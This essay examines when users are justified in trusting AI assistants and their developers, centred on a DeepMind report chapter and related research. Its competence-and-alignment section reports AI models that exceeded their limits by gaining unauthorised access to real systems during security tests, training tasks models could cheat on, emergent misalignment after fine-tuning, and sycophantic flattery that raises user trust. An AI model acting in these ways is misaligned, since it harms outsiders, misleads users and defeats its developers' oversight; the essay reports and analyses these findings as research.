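# Trust in AI assistants and their developers in Google DeepMind's Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants report

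## What the report means by trust, and whether AI can be trusted at all

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a book-length report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published in April 2024. The report defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Chapter 12, by Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, discusses when users are right to trust such an assistant and when they are right to trust its developer, the organisation that builds or deploys it.

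In June 2024 the same four, joined by Kevin McKee and Verena Rieser, presented a reworked version at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The two texts share much of their structure and many sentences, but they start from different places. The chapter opens with experiments on how people come to trust machines, and its goal is "well-calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches what an assistant or developer can do and aims to do. In the conference paper, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) start from the philosophy of trust and ask when trust is "justified". Their reason is that laboratory experiments tend to isolate a system from the company behind it, and that some of this research assumes more trust is better because trust drives adoption. A company could use such findings to win trust that its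 product does not deserve.

They called their approach speculative because highly capable assistants did not yet exist. Such assistants are now on sale. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that subscribers paying $20 a month could use OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for them.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Both the chapter and the paper begin with the idea that trust is directed, meaning that A trusts B with regard to some task X. A patient may trust her doctor to treat a heart complaint but not to choose her investments, or even to operate on her knee. Her trust is an attitude she holds, while the doctor is trustworthy if he deserves her trust for that task. People often have one without the other, since a charming fraud may win trust and a good doctor with a cold manner may not.

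Trust also involves vulnerability. The chapter adopts a definition from management research, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to that person, whether or not the other party can be monitored.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on a prediction of how it will behave, without regard to its motives or values. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a short introduction to the late philosopher's work, gives the examples of bus timetables and chairs. People rely on a chair, but nobody can sensibly accuse it of betrayal if it collapses. The patient expects more of her doctor than regular behaviour. She expects him to mean well by her, or to do what he has undertaken to do, and she will hold it against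 him if he neglects her.

Manzini and colleagues add the notion of confidence, or "assured reliance", which is not among the chapter's definitions. Suppose the patient falls ill in a strange city and goes to the nearest hospital. She knows nothing about the staff's motives, but she knows that doctors need qualifications, that professional norms bind them and that the law gives her some protection. She expects decent care because of these outside assurances.

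Evidence reduces the need for trust. The more the patient knows about her doctor's record, the less she has to take on trust, and if she had a guarantee, she would not need to trust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that, past some threshold, the more we watch and constrain someone, the less we trust them. Both the chapter and the paper conclude from this that documentation from a developer can replace some of the trust that users would otherwise have to place in it.

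### What "justified" means

In a footnote, Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses in which trust can be justified. It may be justified because the trusted party is trustworthy, or because the evidence available to the person trusting supports thinking so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the word "justified" for the evidential sense and calls trust "well-grounded" when the trusted party is trustworthy. A patient who trusts a quack after studying his expertly forged certificates has justified trust that is not well-grounded. If a patient picks an excellent surgeon because she likes his tie, her trust is well-grounded but not justified.

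Manzini and colleagues hold that trustworthiness is what ultimately matters. But users have only their evidence to go on, so the paper's official sense of justified trust is trust supported by the user's evidence. When Manzini and colleagues set out conditions for justified trust in assistants, which concern competence and alignment with the user, they openly switch to a sense that requires the assistant to actually be trustworthy. The two senses are compatible, but readers need to notice which one is being used, because a user could have excellent evidence in favour of an assistant that fails every one of those conditions.

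Under the report's evidential standard, good enough evidence makes trust reasonable but not obligatory. On a stricter standard, withholding trust despite such evidence would be a mistake. The permissive standard fits how trust works between people. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them to agree on whether to trust that person. The permissive standard also means that a cautious user who declines to trust a good assistant has not necessarily reasoned badly, though she may lose something by it.

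### The category-error objection

All of this assumes that an assistant is the kind of thing a person can trust, as does much of public policy. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", a phrase it applied to the technology itself as well as the people and organisations around it. *Caveat Usor* (2023) uses the term "trust enthusiasts" for those who think that developers should build trustworthy AI and that everyone can and should then trust it. A number of philosophers disagree and hold that talk of trusting AI is a category error.

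Ryan's reply to the Commission's group starts from a five-part definition of trust. Someone who trusts another to do X is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if things go wrong. Ryan grants that AI can meet these three conditions, but sees a problem with the other two, which require the trusted party to be capable of betrayal and to act from the right sort of motive.

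Theories of trust differ on what that motive is. On affective accounts it is goodwill: the trusted person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that a programmer can make a machine imitate that response, but that nothing matters to the machine. On normative accounts the trusted person has a commitment to the other and can properly be blamed for breaking it, whereas AI cannot bear blame. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is a calculated bet on someone's future behaviour. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan denies that meeting it amounts to trust. He borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can count on him as long as the sanctions last, but a theory based only on past behaviour would have to conclude that they can trust him.

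Ryan also has a practical worry that if people call AI trustworthy, its makers can more easily disown what it does. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to escape responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. He limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and today's assistants are much broader. But most of his argument still applies to them, because being able to do more things does not make a system answerable for what it does.

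Manzini and colleagues also cite Hawley in support of the objection, but her account was about trust in general and differs from the goodwill theories. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, Hawley held that commitment, rather than motives or goodwill, distinguishes trust from reliance. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it; to distrust them is to believe in the commitment and not rely on them. If someone always brings too much lunch to work, a colleague who counts on the leftovers is relying without trusting, because the person bringing lunch hasn't committed to feeding anyone. An assistant, then, might fail to be a proper object of trust because it has no goodwill or because it has no commitments. These objections need to be kept separate because companies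 do make commitments, whatever one thinks of their goodwill.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, apply the objection to products such as Alexa and Siri. They open with an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. In their view, software cannot have an obligation to act in a user's best interest, so the right question about a navigation app is how reliable each of its components is.

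### Three replies

Both the chapter and the paper answer that people experience their dealings with AI as trust, often while knowing that it is a machine. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a study whose participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. They add that how people treat AI is a separate question from whether the philosophers are right about it. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp go further in *Trustworthy AI*, their 2024 reply to commentators. They argue that people take themselves to trust a well-maintained new car and to distrust a neighbour's wreck, so a theory that makes betrayal essential to trust has to explain why everyone is mistaken about this.

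That seems easy to explain, since in everyday speech "trust" often just means "rely on", as the chapter itself notes, and the car is a good example. The moon is also an odd comparison because nobody has assigned it a task; a bridge or a lift would have been a better test. Ryan's answer is that people do have this attitude of trust but that it is misplaced, and he seems to be right. The experience of trust shows that users make themselves vulnerable, which is a good reason to study what they feel and who might exploit it, but it cannot show that an assistant deserves their trust.

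The chapter and the paper also argue that trust in AI can be derivative: a user may trust an assistant because they trust the people who designed it or the experts who tested it. Ryan accepts that people can trust developers, but argues that this trust doesn't extend to the AI itself. eBay users, he says, trust the company to control fraud, while relying on its software. If he is right, derivative trust is trust in a company combined with reliance on its product, and most of his objection still holds.

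It also needs companies to be proper objects of trust, which is disputed. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. Manzini and colleagues' own discussion of confidence raises another difficulty. They report an argument that people who cannot form beliefs about the motives inside an organisation should depend on outside assurances instead of trust, particularly where the organisation's interests may conflict with theirs. This description fits commercial AI developers well. By that reasoning, most users should aim for confidence in developers, and trust them only on matters the assurances don't cover.

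The reply from uncertainty, which appears only in the paper, is the most ambitious of the three because it tries to show that "reliance" is the wrong word for what users do. Reliance, in the critics' sense, applies to things that behave with law-like regularity, a phrase the paper takes from Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (2022). Modern AI systems are less regular than that. They are opaque and complex, operate in complicated social settings, and learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, so they sometimes depart from what their users want and even from what their developers intended. Users are therefore uncertain about how the systems will behave, and uncertainty is intrinsic to trust. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the concept of trust can apply to AI because of this uncertainty, even if it would be a mistake to credit AI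 with motives and commitments.

The conclusion does not follow. Trust may require uncertainty, but we can be uncertain about something without trusting it. A farmer who sows before the rains is uncertain and vulnerable, but she does not trust the clouds. Ryan himself gives the example of a dog that tears up the couch when left alone, which leaves its owner disappointed but not betrayed. He accepts that AI involves risk and vulnerability, and still concludes that we rely on it rather than trust it. Uncertainty does not rule out reliance either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Richard Holton's view that to rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts, as commuters with a bad bus service do every morning.

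In a further footnote, Manzini and colleagues come close to conceding the objectors' point that AI cannot betray anyone. They write that uncertainty between people exists because the trusted person may betray expectations about their motives and commitments, whereas uncertainty with AI comes from the system's opacity, complexity and autonomy, and from its surroundings. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis use some of the same facts to explain why people talk of trust at all. A voice assistant does so many things through one simple interface that a user would struggle to name what she relies on it for, so she talks of trusting it instead.

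The paper's remarks on safety research suggest a better argument. An assistant, unlike the weather, can go wrong by competently pursuing something other than what the user wanted. The user is then uncertain about what the system is aiming at, and a good track record is weaker evidence than it would be for a chair, because a system with the wrong aim may behave well until circumstances change. She therefore has reason to ask about its aims, much as she would with a person. This does not make the machine answerable for anything, and one can dispute whether its aims amount to motives, but the rest of the account needs only the point that predicting from past behaviour is not enough.

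Neither text depends on refuting the objection. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems "cannot truly betray human trust". In the chapter, the four authors say that they use "trust" in a broader sense than philosophers do. They also accept the critics' warnings that talk of trustworthy AI may encourage people to see machines as persons, and that companies may use it to look ethical without being so, which is known as ethics washing.

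### Between agents and tools

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, see a dilemma in existing theories of trust. Agential accounts hold that only full agents can be trustworthy, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense. Reliability accounts allow AI to be trustworthy, but only by reducing trustworthiness to reliability, so mere tools can be trustworthy too.

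Simion and Kelp's own theory shows how hard it is to steer between the two. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises it as the view that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. This gives AI systems a standard to meet, but the designers choose the function. A shopping assistant designed to steer customers towards expensive goods, with a long record of doing so successfully, would therefore seem to count as highly trustworthy, which is not what its customers would expect.

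Purves and colleagues instead treat an AI system as a complex, distributed part of a larger institution, and they model trust in it on trust in institutions. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the setting in which it works, and publicly provides evidence of both. They offer this as an analysis of what trustworthiness is, in contrast to familiar lists of criteria such as fairness, accountability and transparency. They regard those criteria as useful diagnostic tests that don't explain why passing them makes a system worthy of trust. They say a system could conceivably lack transparency and still be trustworthy.

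This account relies on responsiveness to moral facts to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability, and it is unclear whether this works. If a system responds to such facts only in the sense that its outputs vary with them in the right way, an objector will call that reliability about a special subject matter. The account also covers only systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. Purves and colleagues argue that no other AI systems are candidates for being trustworthy or untrustworthy. The account therefore excludes an assistant that books holidays, but it might include one that controls access to healthcare or government benefits, a possibility Manzini and colleagues raise.

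Even where the two accounts overlap, they can lead to different verdicts. Manzini and colleagues want an assistant to be in line with its user's values and interests, whereas responsiveness to moral facts requires considering everyone a decision affects. An assistant that helped its user cheat a stranger could therefore satisfy the user and still fail to respond to moral facts. The accounts also differ on whether a system needs public evidence to be trustworthy. If a developer built an excellent system but kept all the proof of it secret, the system would be trustworthy on the FAccT paper's account, though its users would lack good grounds for trusting it, while on the account of Purves and colleagues it would not be trustworthy until the evidence was public.

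## Competence and alignment in assistants and developers

A user who asks an assistant to book a trip depends on both the software and the company behind it. Either may lack the ability to do the job, or may be working towards something other than what she wants. The chapter distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that an assistant or developer can do what it is supposed to do, from alignment trust, which is trust that it acts in line with the user's interests and values.

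The chapter's definition of competence trust mentions only the assistant. In the conference paper, Manzini and colleagues apply both competence trust and alignment trust to assistants and developers, and state four conditions, one for each combination.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | (a.1) It has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. | (a.2) It is aligned with the user's values and interests. |
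| **Developer** | (b.1) It has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities. | (b.2) It has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that is aligned with the user. |

An assistant needs to be both competent and aligned with the user's interests. Skill at finding flights doesn't help the user if the assistant picks them for someone else's benefit, and an assistant that pursues the user's interests can still lose them money by making calculation errors. The user may not notice, because people often delegate tasks they lack the expertise to check, such as managing their finances.

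Manzini and colleagues add the bottom row because they think an assistant can meet the first two conditions only if it has a suitable developer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a careless company might build a good assistant by luck, and a greedy one might build one to keep its customers. But a developer can change its assistant with any update, and alignment that depends on luck or competition may not survive the change. Users would then be like the women in the example Ryan borrows, who can count on their sexist employer only while the sanctions last. The developer conditions make more sense as conditions for an assistant to stay trustworthy, which matters to anyone who plans to use it for years.

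Condition (b.2) includes competence as well as motives because good intentions are not enough to produce an aligned assistant. Developers train an assistant on examples and rewards rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it may pursue something they never intended. It is less clear why motives appear only in (b.2). A company that could build a reliable assistant but skimps on testing to save money satisfies (b.1) as worded, yet its product may still fail.

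### The holiday assistant and the medical assistant

Two examples in both the chapter and the paper show how the conditions work. In one, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. The assistant can book holidays and the developer has built what it meant to build, so both are competent. The assistant fails the alignment condition because its choices respond to payments that have nothing to do with the user's wishes, and the developer fails on motives. More technical skill would not help and might make the steering harder to spot. If the user knew about the payments, she could treat the assistant like a travel agent on commission and compare prices elsewhere.

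In the other example, a developer fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further, on posts from a Reddit forum where people without medical training discuss their health. The resulting medical assistant is likely to give compelling but unsafe advice. Manzini and colleagues class this as accidental misalignment, because the assistant departs from what its developer wanted. But most people would call a doctor who had learned medicine from an internet forum incompetent.

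The right description depends on how the training changed the model. If the model never learned any medicine, it lacks the knowledge to give good advice. But large models usually meet plenty of sound medicine in their earlier training, and fine-tuning on the forum might teach such a model to talk like the forum without removing that knowledge. It would then be able to give the user good advice but fail to do so, which is closer to misalignment.

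There is some evidence that this can happen. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers to open questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned more probability to the true answers, and it lost little general capability. It also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With the mathematics training data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the answers in it became more wrong. However, the model's knowledge was not fully preserved. As the training data became more wrong, a probe of the model's internal activity became less able to distinguish the trained answers from the truth.

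*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports a similar spread in GPT-4o after training on deliberately incorrect advice about health and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. But people on a health forum are mostly trying to help, and some of their advice is right. When Wang and colleagues trained the standard version of GPT-4o on human-written material with natural errors, such as poor answers to mathematics questions, misalignment was below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent. None of that material was medical, and they did not rule out the effect for other human data. Still, the result suggests that the Reddit-trained assistant would be more likely to give confident bad advice than to become malicious.

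The developer's skill also affects the outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent misalignment of this broad kind in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear after a model had nearly mastered its training task. In their tests with medical data, stopping training early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

The medical example is therefore a mixed case. Competence and alignment are distinct only if alignment concerns what the assistant aims to do and competence concerns how well it does it. If alignment just meant that the results serve the user's interests, every incompetent assistant would be misaligned, and the table's two columns would no longer be distinct. Developers need the distinction because supplying missing knowledge is a different fix from correcting a training target. It is less useful to patients and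 other users, who cannot tell which fault produced the bad advice they receive. *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study of AI coding assistants, applies the paper's test and concludes that programmers have little evidence of either competence or alignment when it comes to security, although their trust remains high.

### Capability without alignment

Greater capability does not make an assistant aligned. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covered four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic judged that they had shown two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting the evidence in whatever way favoured continuing. The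 other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as pointing to a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but used that ability poorly while pursuing the task.

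Greater capability does not necessarily make alignment worse, either. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable model in the set. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact rates. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated.

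The incidents also illustrate why a developer needs competence as well as good motives. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that flawed training tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, especially tasks that a model can cheat on or cannot solve without cheating. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and a review flagged problems in over 10% of those in use. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but does not think they were the only cause. If it is right, a developer that wanted aligned models lacked some of the skill to produce them. But the company also chose how quickly to produce tasks, so its competence is hard to separate from its priorities.

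### Developers as institutions

The chapter focuses on trust in the organisation that develops an assistant rather than in its staff, for reasons given in a footnote. Many people share responsibility for a modern AI system, users can hardly discern each person's motives, and users deal with these people only through the organisation. Developers include states and independent researchers as well as corporations. All of them have aims that may compete with the user's, such as profit, national priorities or a researcher's reputation. Users also know much less than developers about how an assistant works, what it optimises for and what safety checks it has undergone.

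The chapter contrasts this with medicine. Doctors tend to share the goal of health with their patients and with society, and long-established norms define what it means to be a good doctor. In the conference paper, Manzini and colleagues leave out the point about shared goals and observe only that AI lacks the well-defined standards of more established sectors. This narrower claim is safer, because doctors have competing interests too, for instance when they earn more by operating than by waiting. The rules that constrain doctors protect patients more than doctors' good motives do, and users of AI assistants have fewer such rules to protect them.

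### From motives to duties

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) points out that a doctor cannot rewrite the terms of the relationship with a patient at will, whereas a developer defines the relationship by designing the assistant and can later revise both. Lange argues that this control gives developers fiduciary duties, the kind that bind a trustee who manages someone else's money.

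The argument starts from three features of long-term use. Developers make continuing choices that affect matters central to users' welfare, such as their time, attention and mental health. Users cannot check those choices or protect themselves against them. They also come to rely on the developer's judgement as they share more information and build habits around the assistant. These features are not enough to make a developer a fiduciary, because employers have similar power over employees without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake to act in the other person's interest. According to Lange, a developer does this implicitly when it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, even if the terms of service deny it.

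The developer therefore has four duties to users. Loyalty means not putting its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's. Care means making competent and informed decisions, which includes trying to discover harms that users cannot see for themselves, such as gradually becoming dependent. Candour means telling users what they need to know to protect their interests, both at the start and when the assistant changes. Good faith limits the grounds on which the developer may change the assistant.

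Lange's example of bad faith is a company that makes its assistant push back against users more often because it thinks this is good for them. The company announces the change, gives its reasons and accepts that it will lose some business. Users who had set up the assistant to work differently can object that they never authorised the company to decide how they should use it, even though the company would seem to pass a test of motives.

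Another advantage of talking about duties in the holiday assistant case is that nobody has to establish why the developer favours certain hotels. Under a test of motives, the developer could reply that they are good hotels. For Lange, a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not it harms anyone. A trustee who invests her client's money in a venture from which she profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. An auditor could find such a conflict in a company's contracts without knowing what anyone there intended. The implied undertaking also gives users the commitment that, on Hawley's account, distinguishes trust from reliance, without assuming that the company has goodwill.

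Lange also offers a way to separate incompetence from disloyalty. A developer that uses satisfaction scores as an imperfect guide to users' interests has, at first, a problem of care. This becomes a problem of loyalty if the developer knows that the scores are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Similarly, the medical assistant's developer would be careless if it failed to realise that the forum's advice was unsafe, and disloyal if it found out but changed nothing because the assistant was popular.

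The duty of loyalty still needs a more precise definition. Lange says that developers may weigh commercial factors but may not act on them where doing so "exclusively" trades the user's interests against their own. Lange also says that a conflict of interest is a breach in itself. By that stricter standard, any developer that trains its assistant to keep users engaged is probably already in breach. The holiday company might not be in breach under the looser standard, since its customers do get their holidays. The account also covers only extended use, so it may not apply to someone who tries an assistant once to book a trip.

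### Whose values count

Manzini and colleagues require a trustworthy assistant to be aligned with its user, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that this leaves open whose interests and values it should follow, since a user's own may be harmful to the user or to others. Under the conditions as worded, an assistant that skilfully and faithfully helps a user commit fraud is trustworthy.

One response is to accept this, since whether an assistant deserves trust depends on who is trusting it. It could deserve the fraudster's trust without deserving his victims' trust. But then the public would learn nothing about whether an assistant is safe to have around from hearing it called "trustworthy". This matters because, in the Anthropic incidents, the models harmed outsiders while trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

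Gabriel and Keeling, two of the chapter's authors, later took the alternative approach of including outsiders in the account. In this work, which Lange summarises, they treat alignment as an arrangement among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. On this view, an assistant may be right to refuse its user, so her trust that it will act in her interests must have limits. The conference paper does not settle who should decide where those limits lie.

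Harm to the user raises a different problem, because a user's values and interests may conflict. A gambler may value his freedom to bet while betting ruins him, and no assistant can fully serve both his values and his interests. Lange's duty of good faith favours the user's choices, with exceptions for legal requirements, abuse prevention and the protection of minors and third parties. This duty helps where the law is clear, but much of the harm people do to themselves and others is legal.

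### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the widespread use of calibrated trust as a goal. Calibrating trust requires a stable standard for judging whether a system is right, which many real decisions lack.

The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants gives the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but that is little evidence that she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced. In decisions like this, people do not know all the options or outcomes, and they may not have settled what they want.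 An assistant can also change what they want, which changes the standard for judging the assistant.

It can be unclear what would make an assistant competent or aligned. This is a serious objection to the chapter, whose stated goal is well-calibrated trust, and to the paper's two conditions on assistants. Manzini and colleagues expect people to use assistants as life coaches, for example. There is no fixed standard for what a life coach should achieve, so it is hard to say whether an assistant can achieve it. As for alignment, an assistant that gradually shifted its user's preferences towards things it could easily provide would appear better and better aligned, and the paper does not specify whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count.

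The objection is weaker against the conditions on developers. Questions such as whether a company takes money from hotels, checks its training data or tells users about changes have definite answers, even when nobody can say which holiday or career would have been best. Some of the difficulty remains, because the developer conditions refer to building an assistant that is capable and aligned. Lange's duties largely avoid it, since they concern how a developer makes its decisions rather than how a user's life turns out. The hiker could have very good reasons to trust the company that made her tool and still not know which path to take. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it does not suit, not that trust is irrelevant.

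## What leads users to trust too much or too little

Users decide how much to trust an assistant based on what they can see of it, which is usually marketing, a conversation and perhaps some results.

Social scientists distinguish two ways people come to trust someone. Cognitive trust comes from thinking about how competent and dependable the other party is, and emotional trust comes from feeling comfortable with them. The chapter allows alignment trust to be of either kind, so this distinction is not the same as the one between competence trust and alignment trust. A user may feel that an assistant is on her side because it is friendly, or she may infer it from the job the assistant does.

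### Routes to too much trust

The chapter and Manzini et al. both trace misplaced trust in AI assistants' competence to several causes. Marketing and the technology press exaggerate what AI can do. Conversational systems produce text that is believable even when false. People also tend to see a system as more competent when it acts without human direction, although letting an assistant send emails unsupervised does not make it better at writing them.

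Trust in alignment can come from an assistant's human-like manner, which makes it seem friendly and familiar. Users may become emotionally attached and assume that the assistant shares their interests and values, even if they know it is a machine. Manzini and colleagues add that long conversations and a memory of earlier ones may lead users to treat an assistant as a trusted friend.

Reasoning can also lead users to trust an assistant too much. Someone who asks for medical advice may expect the assistant to be committed to her health, as a doctor would be, although it isn't bound by a doctor's professional duties.

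### The older evidence

The chapter's main empirical source is a pre-ChatGPT review, published in 2020 by the management researchers Glikson and Woolley, of experiments on human trust in AI. According to the chapter, trust in robots started low and rose as people worked with them, a pattern also common between humans. Trust in virtual agents, and in AI embedded in other software, started high and fell with use, possibly because the systems fell short of expectations. People trusted AI more readily with data analysis than with tasks that require social skill. Glikson and Woolley concluded that human-likeness mattered specifically for emotional trust, while transparency, reliability and socially responsive behaviour helped build cognitive trust.

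The fall in trust may not mean that experience corrects overtrust, because it was observed with an earlier generation of systems that gave people many reasons to be disappointed. People also learn only from the failures they notice, and a user who books an overpriced hotel on her assistant's advice may never find out that she overpaid. Glikson and Woolley warned that the evidence relied too heavily on short experiments with small samples, and that trust probably develops differently over longer periods and when more is at stake.

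### Too little trust

Users can also underestimate an assistant's competence, which can expose them to much the same harms as trusting it too much. The chapter gives the example of people who tried an old version and have not noticed that updates have added abilities such as persuading users with the help of their personal data, starting payments and imitating a user's voice on the phone. Someone who doesn't know about these abilities may take too few precautions. She might leave her assistant connected to her bank account because she thinks it can only draft emails.

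Refusing a useful tool is a more familiar kind of undertrust. Manzini and colleagues worry that people who distrust well-aligned assistants will miss out on personalised education and good advice, and perhaps on services such as healthcare if assistants come to control access to them. They suggest that this distrust may be concentrated among older people and in communities that earlier technologies disadvantaged, which would widen existing inequalities. They give no data on how these groups view assistants.

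By the report's own evidential standard, some distrust of AI assistants would be reasonable. If earlier systems treated a community badly, its members have evidence about how the next one may treat them. Better evidence about the assistant might help, but telling them to be more trusting would not.

Even experts can make mistakes by trusting an AI too little, as well as too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on how AI assistants should respond to users' trust, reports that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Raising or lowering the doctors' trust in every case would therefore reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. To make fewer mistakes overall, they would need to trust the AI more when it is right than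 when it is wrong.

### Person-like assistants

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether people trust an assistant more when it offers more functions or explains its output. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. They randomly varied whether the panel offered only a summary or also topic tags and a fact-check, and whether it explained why it had produced them. Participants who saw all three functions thought the assistant could do more things, but they did not reliably think it more intelligent or trust it more. The explanation had no reliable effect on any outcome. About a quarter of the people who received one did not register it, so this is only weak evidence against the older finding that transparency builds trust.

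Mao and colleagues divided trust into belief in the assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it is honest and principled) and its benevolence (whether it has the user's interests in mind). In a correlational analysis, participants who found the assistant more person-like also tended to think it more benevolent. With perceived intelligence held constant, participants who rated the assistant one standard deviation more person-like rated its benevolence 0.335 standard deviations higher on average. The corresponding figures for integrity and ability were 0.071 and 0.015, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

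This fits the claim that a human-like manner encourages trust in alignment. However, nobody varied how human-like the assistant was, and participants answered all these questions in one survey. People who already thought the assistant was kind may have seen it as more of a person for that reason. The assistant was also a fixed panel that could not chat, and participants rated it only 2.61 out of 7 on average for being person-like. An assistant that talks to someone every day might have quite a different effect.

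The results also complicate the account in the conference paper, where Manzini and colleagues say in a footnote that alignment covers both integrity and benevolence. If the pattern holds more widely, a person-like manner may lead users to think an assistant is on their side without making them think it is more honest. Researchers would miss this difference if they asked users only about "alignment".

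Perceived intelligence was associated with all three kinds of trust, most strongly with trust in ability (0.651) but also with trust in benevolence (0.364). If this link is causal, users will credit assistants with better intentions as the assistants become more capable. The Anthropic incidents show why that could be a mistake.

### Assistants that agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, provide randomised evidence on another source of trust: sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In their first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from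 their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

The questionnaire measured performance trust (being capable and dependable) separately from moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill). These are close to competence trust and alignment trust. Sycophantic answers raised performance trust by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second, and moral trust by 6% and 9%. The answers also made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Participants described the sycophantic assistant in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as people who had used the other version did.

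A user can reasonably trust an adviser more for agreeing with her if she has good reason to think she is right and the adviser would have disagreed had she been wrong. A sycophantic assistant would have agreed either way, so its agreement is not evidence of good judgement. She cannot tell whether an assistant is sycophantic from a conversation in which it agrees with her.

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the answer sounded like a machine or a close friend. The friendly style had a modest effect on moral trust, and the effect depended on whether the answer was sycophantic. They report no such effect on performance trust. The Reddit study found roughly the same pattern, but this experiment has the advantage that the researchers assigned the style at random.

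In the live experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of being condemned. The experiment also cannot show how a sycophantic assistant compares with an ordinary one.

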